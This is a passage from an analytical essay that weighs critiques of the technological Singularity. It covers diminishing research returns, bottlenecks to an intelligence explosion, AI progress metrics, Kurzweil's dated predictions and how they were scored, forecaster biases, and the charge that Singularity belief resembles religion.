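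Nordmann also criticised people who apply Moore's law to other fields. In 2002 a person could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and in 2006 about 40. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. The forecast was too early, as Nordmann expected, but the technology went much further than his dismissive tone suggests. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a paralysed woman with electrodes implanted in her brain had produced text at 62 words a minute by trying to speak, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

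### Does each advance get harder?

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake" in MIT Technology Review. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, the brain, which gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it because each closer look reveals more variation. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. They argued that scientists therefore need ever more specialised knowledge and complicated theories to study the brain.

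Allen disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen thought none of these would succeed in time.

Kurzweil answered the point about the brain in his exchange with More, and again in his reply to Allen. The genome guides the building of the brain, and he put its compressed size at only about 23 million bytes, so the basic design must be much simpler than the finished organ, most of which consists of repeated patterns and the results of learning. This is a good reason to think the design is finite and fairly compact, but a weaker one to think people will understand it soon, because a short set of instructions can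 be very hard to follow. The genome works only inside a living cell, in a body that grows for years and learns from its surroundings.

The complexity brake turned out to be a poor argument about AI, though it may still slow progress in medicine and neuroscience. Engineers built large language models without understanding the brain in detail. They trained networks on huge amounts of text, which is closest to the third of Allen's routes, and they don't fully understand the resulting models either.

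A more general version has held up better. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Part of his evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each improvement needs many more researchers than the last, Thorstad argues, the progress of self-improving machines should also slow.

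The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. An eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Over the same roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, which agrees with the figure that Davidson and colleagues give for computing power per dollar. Ideas did become harder to find, but output grew much faster than effort, so the exponent for chips was far above 1. To refute the feedback loop, a critic has to show that the returns are below 1, not just that research takes more effort.

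Thorstad also argues that a process with many parts can't go faster than its slowest part. If AI writes programs a hundred times faster but still needs the same number of hours to test them on scarce computers, most of the gain disappears. Nobody knows how far researchers can work around such bottlenecks. High returns on chip research don't remove this objection, because those returns came from an industry that expanded its staff, factories and tools together.

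### Can computers think their way to faster progress?

Some critics accept that computers will keep getting faster but doubt that speed will make them intelligent. The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He saw no reason at all to believe in a coming Singularity and compared it to domed cities and nuclear-powered cars, which people had also imagined in detail.

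Kurzweil had answered an earlier form of this objection in 2002 with the example of speech recognition. A program that cost $5,000 in 1985 recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training by its user. By 2002 a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. The example shows that software improved as well as hardware, but speech recognition is a narrow skill, so Pinker could have accepted the example and kept his objection.

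Large language models are a better test of Pinker's objection. The developers of the early GPT models kept the same basic method but used far more computing power and text, and the resulting systems could do many things their predecessors could not. Pinker was right that power does nothing without a suitable method. But once engineers had one, more power produced more ability, and in that respect the evidence has weakened his objection considerably.

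However, each large advance took a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so steady progress in ability needs exponential growth in resources. Thorstad makes this one of his main arguments, because it means computing power can grow exponentially while intelligence grows only steadily. Davidson and colleagues reply that abilities would still accelerate if effective compute grew faster than exponentially, as it would with an exponent above 1. The objection is therefore strong against Kurzweil's charts, but its strength against the intelligence explosion depends on the exponent, which is still unsettled.

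In *Thinkism*, the writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and argues that not much would happen the next day. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary facts aren't there. Scientists have to run experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

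Kelly doubted, among other feats, that an AI could solve protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory measurement. It needed far less time for each new protein than an experiment would, which counts against Kelly. But its speed depended on earlier experiments, because DeepMind had trained it on a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

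A reader of Kelly's essay suggested that scientists could experiment on detailed computer models of the world, which would make the experiment itself a form of thinking. Kelly had partly anticipated this. Someone must still check the model against the real thing, and faster computing doesn't speed up the real thing.

Kelly's objection is stronger in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, and AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the main delay in the software loop is about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, and that improvements made after training take less time. New chip designs take many months to come into wide use, and new factories take years. Kelly's objection is therefore still a strong argument against rapid cures for ageing and against a Singularity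 that changes everything in a week, but a much weaker argument that AI research itself can't accelerate.

### How quickly can organisations change?

More told Kurzweil that his double exponential might describe the invention of new technologies but not their effects. As an adviser to businesses on change, he had watched many companies buy good software for managing customer relations and then fail to benefit because they planned poorly or kept procedures and incentives that no longer suited the work. His other examples were fuel cells, which had existed for decades with little effect on energy supply, and programming tools, which seemed to improve slowly compared with hardware. He expected "the slower holding back the faster", and thought this might delay the transition by two years or by twenty. He declined to give a date because he could not express these delays in an equation.

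He also thought Kurzweil's equations might overstate progress in the early years, when people hold technology back, and understate it near the end, when machines might remove those human limits. Kurzweil replied that adoption was accelerating too, and showed a chart in which newer inventions had taken less time to reach a quarter of the American population. That answers More's point about consumers better than his point about companies. A person can sign up for a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that wants to use one in treatment has to change its records, training and rules on who is responsible for mistakes.

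The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the same objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the spread of those products through society. A breakthrough in methods can happen quickly, but they expect the spread to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took almost forty years.

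Very fast growth in one technology evidently doesn't make the whole economy grow at the same speed. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) noted that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Over recent centuries, population had doubled every 70 years or so and consumption per person every 35. At those rates, over fifty years computing power multiplies by more than 30 million and total consumption by between four and five.

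In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2018, worked out the conditions under which advances in computing would speed up growth across the whole economy. The answer depends largely on how easily people can replace other things with information technology. If computing becomes almost free but people still want houses, meals and nursing care that computers can't provide, they will spend most of their money on those things, and slow growth in those industries will limit overall growth. If computing can easily replace other goods, or workers, it will make up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth will speed up.

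Nordhaus checked the statistics for signs that computers were replacing workers on the necessary scale. If they were, productivity growth would accelerate, a rising share of national income would go to the owners of capital, and information technology would make up a rising share of that capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and productivity growth was not accelerating. The two shares were rising, but at that pace they would take about a century to reach the levels the theory requires. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

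These tests are the best available evidence about the economy, because Nordhaus derived them from a stated theory before comparing it with the data. His data, however, come from before ChatGPT. The tests would also be slow to detect an intelligence explosion that began inside a few laboratories, since it would affect national statistics only after other businesses had put the new systems to use. They are strong evidence that computing had not transformed economic growth by 2021, but they provide little evidence about whether AI research can accelerate.

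### Is AI itself accelerating?

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months, which is still much faster than the long-run trend.

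The measure has limits. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. A model that completes half of a set of well-defined tasks may also be of little use to an employer who needs it to succeed nearly every time on less clearly defined work.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. A later update, with data up to September 2026, put the rate at about 14 points a year since September 2024. On this index, progress sped up once and has been steady since, whereas an intelligence explosion would require it to keep speeding up.

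These measurements weaken any claim that AI had reached the flat part of its S-curve by 2026. They can't show that the feedback loop sustains itself, because AI companies were also spending far more on computers in those years. In Kurzweil's equations, rising spending is enough to produce acceleration even when p is 1. That acceleration would end when companies could no longer increase their spending so quickly.

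To find the exponent, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from those of money and additional staff. METR tried to do this for Anthropic in November 2026, and estimated that AI's help caused the near doubling in the company's pace of progress. If AI caused a second doubling in less time than the first, that would be much stronger evidence that the exponent is above 1.

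## Predicted dates and whether the idea can be tested

Critics of the Singularity often complain that the dates predicted for it keep passing without it happening. They also say the idea is too vague for any evidence to count against it. No single claim can have both faults, because only a definite prediction can fail. But supporters have made both definite and vague claims, so each complaint is fair for some of those claims.

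### Where the best-known dates stand

I. J. Good's predicted date was clearly wrong. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Vinge predicted in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, adding that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he was keeping to those dates.

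Vinge's thirty-year prediction period ended in March 2023. By late 2026 AI systems outperformed most people at many tasks, but nobody had shown that any of them could "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", as he put it in 2010. His wider range of dates runs until the end of 2030.

Vinge also predicted that if the Singularity were not coming, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that further improvements required. The clock speed of ordinary processors did almost stop rising around 2005, but the cause was heat. Manufacturers kept increasing total performance by putting more processors on each chip.

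Kurzweil's two main dates are still in the future. In his exchange with More, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029 and the Singularity to come around 2045. More expected the Singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil also called it conservative to expect that scientists would fully reverse-engineer the human brain by 2029. That now looks very unlikely. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't explain how a brain works.

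### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has bet money on his 2029 date. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

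Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with people and a computer, and the computer passes if they can't reliably tell which is which. Turing left many details open, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

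These conditions are much stricter than those of the tests machines have already passed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that, in five-minute conversations with a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, judges picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. A two-hour interview gives a judge far more time to notice a contradiction or return to an earlier answer.

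The bet still appears to be open. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, showed 52 and 55 percent for two markets on the same bet. Part of the uncertainty is about the judges, because the rules let a committee choose them. On a separate Metaculus question about a long test with informed, adversarial judges, the median estimate was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030.

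Neither outcome would show whether a Singularity is coming. Kurzweil told More that a machine could pass the test without immediately changing human life deeply enough to count as a Singularity, which is why he predicted the Singularity would come sixteen years later.

### One prediction against a 2023 processor

Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power are easier to check. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and in 2002 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023.

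In January 2023 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a graphics processor for home computers, at $799. Nvidia rates it at about 40 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second (additions and multiplications of numbers with about seven significant digits). At that price, $1,000 buys about 50 trillion operations per second, or 5 × 10^13. Kurzweil's figure is 400 times as high, and the gap would be larger if the price included the rest of the computer.

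The gap shrinks if less precise arithmetic counts. AI programs often work well with 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, and the chip handles these much faster. Its speed doubles again when half the numbers in a neural network are zeros that it can skip.

| What counts as a calculation | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point operation | 5 × 10^13 | 400 times |
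| 8-bit operation | 4 × 10^14 | 50 times |
| 8-bit operation, skipping zeros | 8 × 10^14 | 25 times |

Nvidia counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If one signal across a connection in the brain corresponds to the pair, every gap in the table doubles. But if Kurzweil meant 2002 dollars, which were worth about $1.70 each in 2023, every gap shrinks by about 40 percent.

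Some measures make the forecast look far worse. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compares an Apple iMac Pro with the same figure of 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which Kurzweil had earlier predicted for a more expensive machine in 2019. The post puts the iMac Pro at about 3 billion operations per second based on clock speed, which would make the forecast nearly seven million times too high. It puts a costlier version at 11 trillion based on floating-point operations, which would make the forecast about 1,800 times too high. Clock speed is a poor measure because a modern chip performs many operations in each tick of its clock.

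The forecast fails on every line of the table. Kurzweil had said in advance that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years, which is true on his own formula. By that formula, $1,000 should have bought 5 × 10^13 calculations per second in mid-2015, so the Nvidia chip arrived about eight years late. But in the formula, computing power per dollar doubles about once a year. Epoch AI found in 2022 that for graphics processors it had doubled only about every two and a half years. At that rate, a 400-fold gap takes more than twenty years to close, and $1,000 would buy the computing power Kurzweil predicted in the mid-2040s.

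### How other people scored Kurzweil

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check of the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He published the results on LessWrong in *Assessing Kurzweil*, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the method in more detail. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged in random order. Each judged at least ten, and one judged them all. They counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

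Of their 531 judgements, 27 percent were "true" and 15 percent "weakly true", while 32 percent were "false" and 14 percent "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the remaining 11 percent. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues gave that result less weight because the group had not worked in random order.

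Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions and counted 102 of 108 as correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another. The second score is 86 percent, and the full title of a 2026 newsletter, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, still includes "86% Accuracy".

The scores differ partly because the reviewers divided up the text differently. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second part true, so Kurzweil got half the credit even though roads had hardly changed. A reviewer who treated the sentence as one prediction would have to accept or reject all of it. Vague wording also allows generous scoring. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that Kurzweil calls a technology "common" once people can buy it, regardless of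 its price or how few people do.

Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 percent was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They saw it as support for Kurzweil's model of steady exponential progress in computing, but took his generous self-assessment as a sign that he learns little from his mistakes. Their praise is reasonable but hard to confirm, since nobody had asked other forecasters in 1999 to judge the same statements. Many of the predictions also depend on each other, so one correct guess about how fast computers would improve can account for a dozen successes.

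Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 12 percent of the statements true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. The prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue scored best. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality, where he had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could mistake them for someone in the room.

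Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42 percent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 percent for predictions twenty years ahead. That is a reason to doubt a date like 2045, which was 43 years away when he gave it to Max More.

### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case. Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data.

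Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same habit in forecasts of other technologies. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that every forecaster lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because half is not a majority and few people live to 100.

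Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a stricter version, in which forecasters expect AI right at the end of their lives. Of 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, they used the 55 for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test. If people tended to predict AI for the end of their lives, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

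These results are stronger evidence against the strict version than against Kelly's. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits Kelly's law, but that date is well before they are likely to die. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas copying a mind or reaching the Singularity might, so hope could have more influence on predicted dates for those. Two examples are suggestive. More's best guess put the Singularity in his eighties or nineties, and he hoped he was being too pessimistic. Kelly wrote that Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day to live until 2045.

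Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. In their data, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that forecasters who choose such a date make their work seem important now but can't be embarrassed by a wrong prediction until late in their careers. Vinge and Kurzweil don't fit this pattern exactly, since Vinge looked thirty years ahead and Kurzweil allowed 27 years for a machine to pass the Turing test.

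### What forecasters expect now

Recent forecasts are about human-level AI rather than the Singularity itself, though most versions of the idea treat human-level AI as the trigger. The predicted dates depend heavily on the definition of human-level AI used in the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median predicted date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

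Forecasters on Metaculus gave much earlier dates in July 2026. They expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. This means a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and a school mathematics exam, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system must also assemble a model car from instructions and pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound. A system could do all of these tasks and still be unable to do a lawyer's job.

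AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 50 percent chance by 2047. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast for that reached 50 percent only in 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events should come close together, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly influenced the answers.

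Predicted dates for AI have recently moved earlier, contrary to the joke that it is always twenty years away. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, though it judged none of the groups especially reliable. Forecasters have erred in both directions. Kurzweil expected many technologies too soon, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests.

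### A version that can fail and a version that can't

Armstrong and colleagues recommend turning any prediction into a statement that evidence could prove false, even if its author never put it that way. They warn against choosing a feeble version of an opponent's claim or a safe version of one's own. The Singularity allows either kind of statement:

| | Testable version | Untestable version |
|---|---|---|
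| Claim | By the end of 2045, AI systems will design better successors without human help, and each doubling of their ability will take less time than the one before | The Singularity is near |
| Deadline | 31 December 2045 | None |
| What would count against it | People still do essential parts of the work, or the doubling times have stopped shrinking | Nothing, because "near" can always mean later |

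The testable version covers only the intelligence explosion and still needs an agreed measure of ability, but it could be shown to be false.

Kelly's complaint that the Singularity is "always 'near' but never arriving" is a fair criticism of the untestable version of the idea, but his own forecast has the same weakness. He expected people to wonder why the Singularity never came, and then one day to look back and decide that it already had. No outcome could prove him wrong, because if nothing dramatic happens, the Singularity is still to come, and if something does, people will recognise it later.

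Kurzweil's prediction of a Singularity in 2045 has a date but no clear test. He wrote pages of rules for deciding whether a machine has passed the Turing test, but he described the Singularity only as a "tear in the fabric of history". Without similar rules for the Singularity, he and his critics could agree on what had happened by 2046 and still disagree about whether he had been right.

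## Is belief in the Singularity a religion?

Critics who find the Singularity too vague to test often compare it to a religious prophecy and like to call it "the rapture of the nerds". The joke combines several accusations, and good evidence for one may not support another.

The rapture is an event that many evangelical Protestants, especially in the United States, expect near the end of the world. The apostle Paul wrote that believers would rise into the clouds to meet Christ, and in the 1830s the preacher John Nelson Darby made this passage part of a timetable for the last days. In his timetable, Christ suddenly takes the faithful, living and dead, and gives them immortal bodies. Everyone else stays behind and suffers years of war and disaster, until Christ returns to rule the earth for a thousand years. Many other Christians, including Catholics, reject this timetable. In the joke, computer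 enthusiasts take the place of the faithful. When superintelligence suddenly arrives, they escape death by becoming software, and everyone else stays behind.

### Who said it first

People usually credit the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds" to the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, a character in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* speaks of "the Rapture for nerds". Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, quotes the same wording. Others changed "for" to "of" as they repeated the joke. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called a joint book *The Rapture of the Nerds*, and Craphound's *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), on Doctorow's website, says they "nicked" the title from MacLeod. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) attributed the new wording to MacLeod's novel,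 and Canavan (2008), in *The Rapture of the Nerds*, shared a Guardian interview in which Stross again credited MacLeod.

MacLeod's novel made the phrase known, but he may not have invented it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion with readers about a later version of the book, Stross said that MacLeod said he had picked up the phrase elsewhere, but Stross couldn't remember where. Transhumanists made a similar joke about themselves. Anders Sandberg's *Transhuman Page* quotes a humorous glossary that defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture", but the quotation is undated, so it doesn't establish which joke came first.

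### Four claims in one joke

A person who calls the Singularity a rapture might mean any of these:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The idea has the structure of end-times belief | A comparison of texts, including predictions that nobody considers religious |
| It descends from religious thought | Signs of influence, such as what its authors read, or differences between cultures |
| People hold it for comfort | Surveys or experiments showing that hope and fear affect belief more than evidence does |
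| It is false or irrational | Evidence about what machines can do, or errors in the believers' reasoning |

A prediction can look like a prophecy without coming from one, and people can take comfort in a prediction that is correct.

### The structure of an apocalypse

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the best-known case that belief in the Singularity resembles religion in structure. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought with popular science books on robotics and AI. In both, he found writers who feel alienated from the present world, want a heavenly new world to replace it, and expect people to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. In the AI version, people suffer in bodies that age and die, and they escape by moving their minds into machines. For a 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists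 and users of the online world *Second Life*.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on Geraci's work to describe the promises people now make about AI: that technology will fix a broken world, extend the life of a mortal body and free the mind from its material limits. These promises closely match Geraci's three elements.

Popular books are evidence that an apocalyptic version of the Singularity exists, but not of how many AI researchers believe in it. Geraci's elements also fit some versions much better than others. They fit Moravec, who imagined people leaving their bodies to live as software, and Kurzweil, who expects to defeat death, but not I. J. Good's original argument, which is only about a machine that can design a better machine and involves no heaven or new bodies.

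In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, made a broader comparison with millennialism, the expectation of a coming age of peace and plenty, named after Christ's thousand-year rule. Hughes borrowed three types from Christian theology. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand years and establish them himself, after a catastrophe. Postmillennialists expect him to return after the thousand years, once people have built a better world themselves. Amillennialists treat the thousand years as a symbol.

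People who compare Max More's surge to Darby's rapture have chosen the wrong kind of millennialism. The rapture belongs to premillennialism, in which human effort can't bring about the new age. The surge is closer to postmillennialism, because More thought it would take "vast amounts of hard work" and might fail.

Hughes drew on the history of religious and political movements and on the writings of transhumanists. He called Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" because its small staff hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would save humanity from hostile ones, which he considered magical thinking. He was partly right, since the institute never built such a machine. But the belief that a few developers could greatly influence the future was not magical, as the importance of a few AI companies in 2026 shows. Hughes also thought millennial movements could usefully push slow institutions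 to deal with real dangers, provided their members watched for the errors that such hopes and fears encourage.

Another supposed resemblance is that believers expect special treatment. Hughes thought most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence. Yudkowsky's version, however, rules out a rapture for a chosen few. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he had argued that a superintelligence would affect all humans in the same way, because the differences between them would be tiny compared with its power. He compared the superintelligence to a tidal wave washing across a pond. A Singularitarian had to be willing to share the fate of the majority, even if it was extinction.

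### Does the idea come from religion?

Historians have long argued that the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian hope. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet thought reason would defeat disease and greatly extend human life. In the nineteenth, the Russian Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fedorov wanted science to resurrect the dead. Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his father sounds much like Fedorov's, but that alone doesn't prove Fedorov influenced him, because anyone who has lost a parent might have the same wish.

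In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from a later book published in ThePrint, Geraci traces the promise of salvation through technology to Christian theology. He also thinks that America's conflict with the Soviet Union produced anxieties that appear in its religion, science and popular culture. The book compares the United States with India, which is a sensible way to test whether the idea came from Christianity. If it depends on Christian culture, it should be weaker in India, where few people are Christians. The test is imperfect, because engineers in India could have got the idea from reading Kurzweil.

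Even clear proof that the idea of the Singularity came from religion would not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had designed the heavens according to geometry, but astronomers accept his laws because they fit the observations.

In his exchange with More, Kurzweil suggested that people's longing for salvation was not necessarily irrational: "Perhaps we have this inclination precisely to anticipate the Singularity." He added that irrational belief systems may have hijacked the idea of the Singularity, rather than being its source.

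More replied that this sounded like teleology, which explains something by the purpose it serves. If people's longing exists to anticipate a future event, someone must have given it to them for that purpose, and More saw no evidence that anyone had designed human beings. He thought the longing might be a side effect of the human desire to understand and solve problems. People who feel helpless want to believe that a higher power can help, whether it is a god, a government or a car mechanic. More considered this irrational only when they take unfounded stories as literal facts.

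More was right about the biology. Natural selection favours traits that helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and it can't prepare a species for an event that has never happened. A weaker form of Kurzweil's idea is possible, in which the desire to escape suffering leads people to invent medicine, computers and eventually superintelligence. This desire would help cause the Singularity, but it would not be evidence that the Singularity is coming.

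### Comfort, and the fear of death

IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* attributes the belief to a yearning to transcend death that is found in all cultures. It says many Singularitarians expect to escape death and illness by copying their consciousness into a computer. Some supporters have made such motives obvious. One writer commenting on Vinge's essay said he believed a singularity was highly likely and that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast.

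Max More, himself part of the movement, worried about the same motive. In More and Kurzweil, he warned that people who wanted sudden salvation might hijack the idea, especially if they thought the Singularity would come on a particular date through the work of others. Vinge's phrase "in the blink of an eye" made him uneasy because he thought it came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". The phrase resembles Paul's promise in the New Testament that believers will change "in the twinkling of an eye".

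Many people who expect superintelligence find no comfort in it. Yudkowsky called the best possible outcome "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, and described it as endless growth for every human being. In the same passage, he accepted that it might be unattainable and that superintelligences might break people up into "spare atoms". He later thought human extinction was by far the most likely outcome. A desire for comfort can't easily explain that belief, although a person might still enjoy feeling important in a catastrophe.

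A proper test of the comfort claim would measure whether people become more confident in the Singularity when they think about their own deaths. The studies of forecasters' life expectancies tested this only indirectly and found little sign that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them.

### Horgan's charge of a cult

The science journalist John Horgan made the accusation more bluntly in 2010. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, he called the Singularity movement a cult and described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful". The New York Times had just published a long article on Kurzweil and his admirers, including the founders of Google. Horgan thought it implied that readers should take the Singularity seriously because such accomplished people believed in it. He answered that he also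 knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

That is a good answer to an appeal to authority. Horgan also gave scientific reasons for his doubts, which don't depend on whether Kurzweil's followers form a cult. Like Paul Allen, he pointed to the growing complexity of biology, and he noted that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, patients had received few of the promised benefits. They have since received some, including a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease that regulators first approved in 2023, but immortality remains as distant as Horgan thought.

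He offered much less evidence for the word "cult", which usually suggests a leader whom members may not question, pressure to conform and severe consequences for leaving. An enthusiastic conference with a critic on the programme is weak evidence of any of these. Yudkowsky wrote in his principles that they were not articles of faith, that supporters could reject most of them without losing their status, and that he had no special authority to define them. He was stricter about mixing the Singularity with mysticism, and wanted supporters to regard anyone who did so as a "poser".

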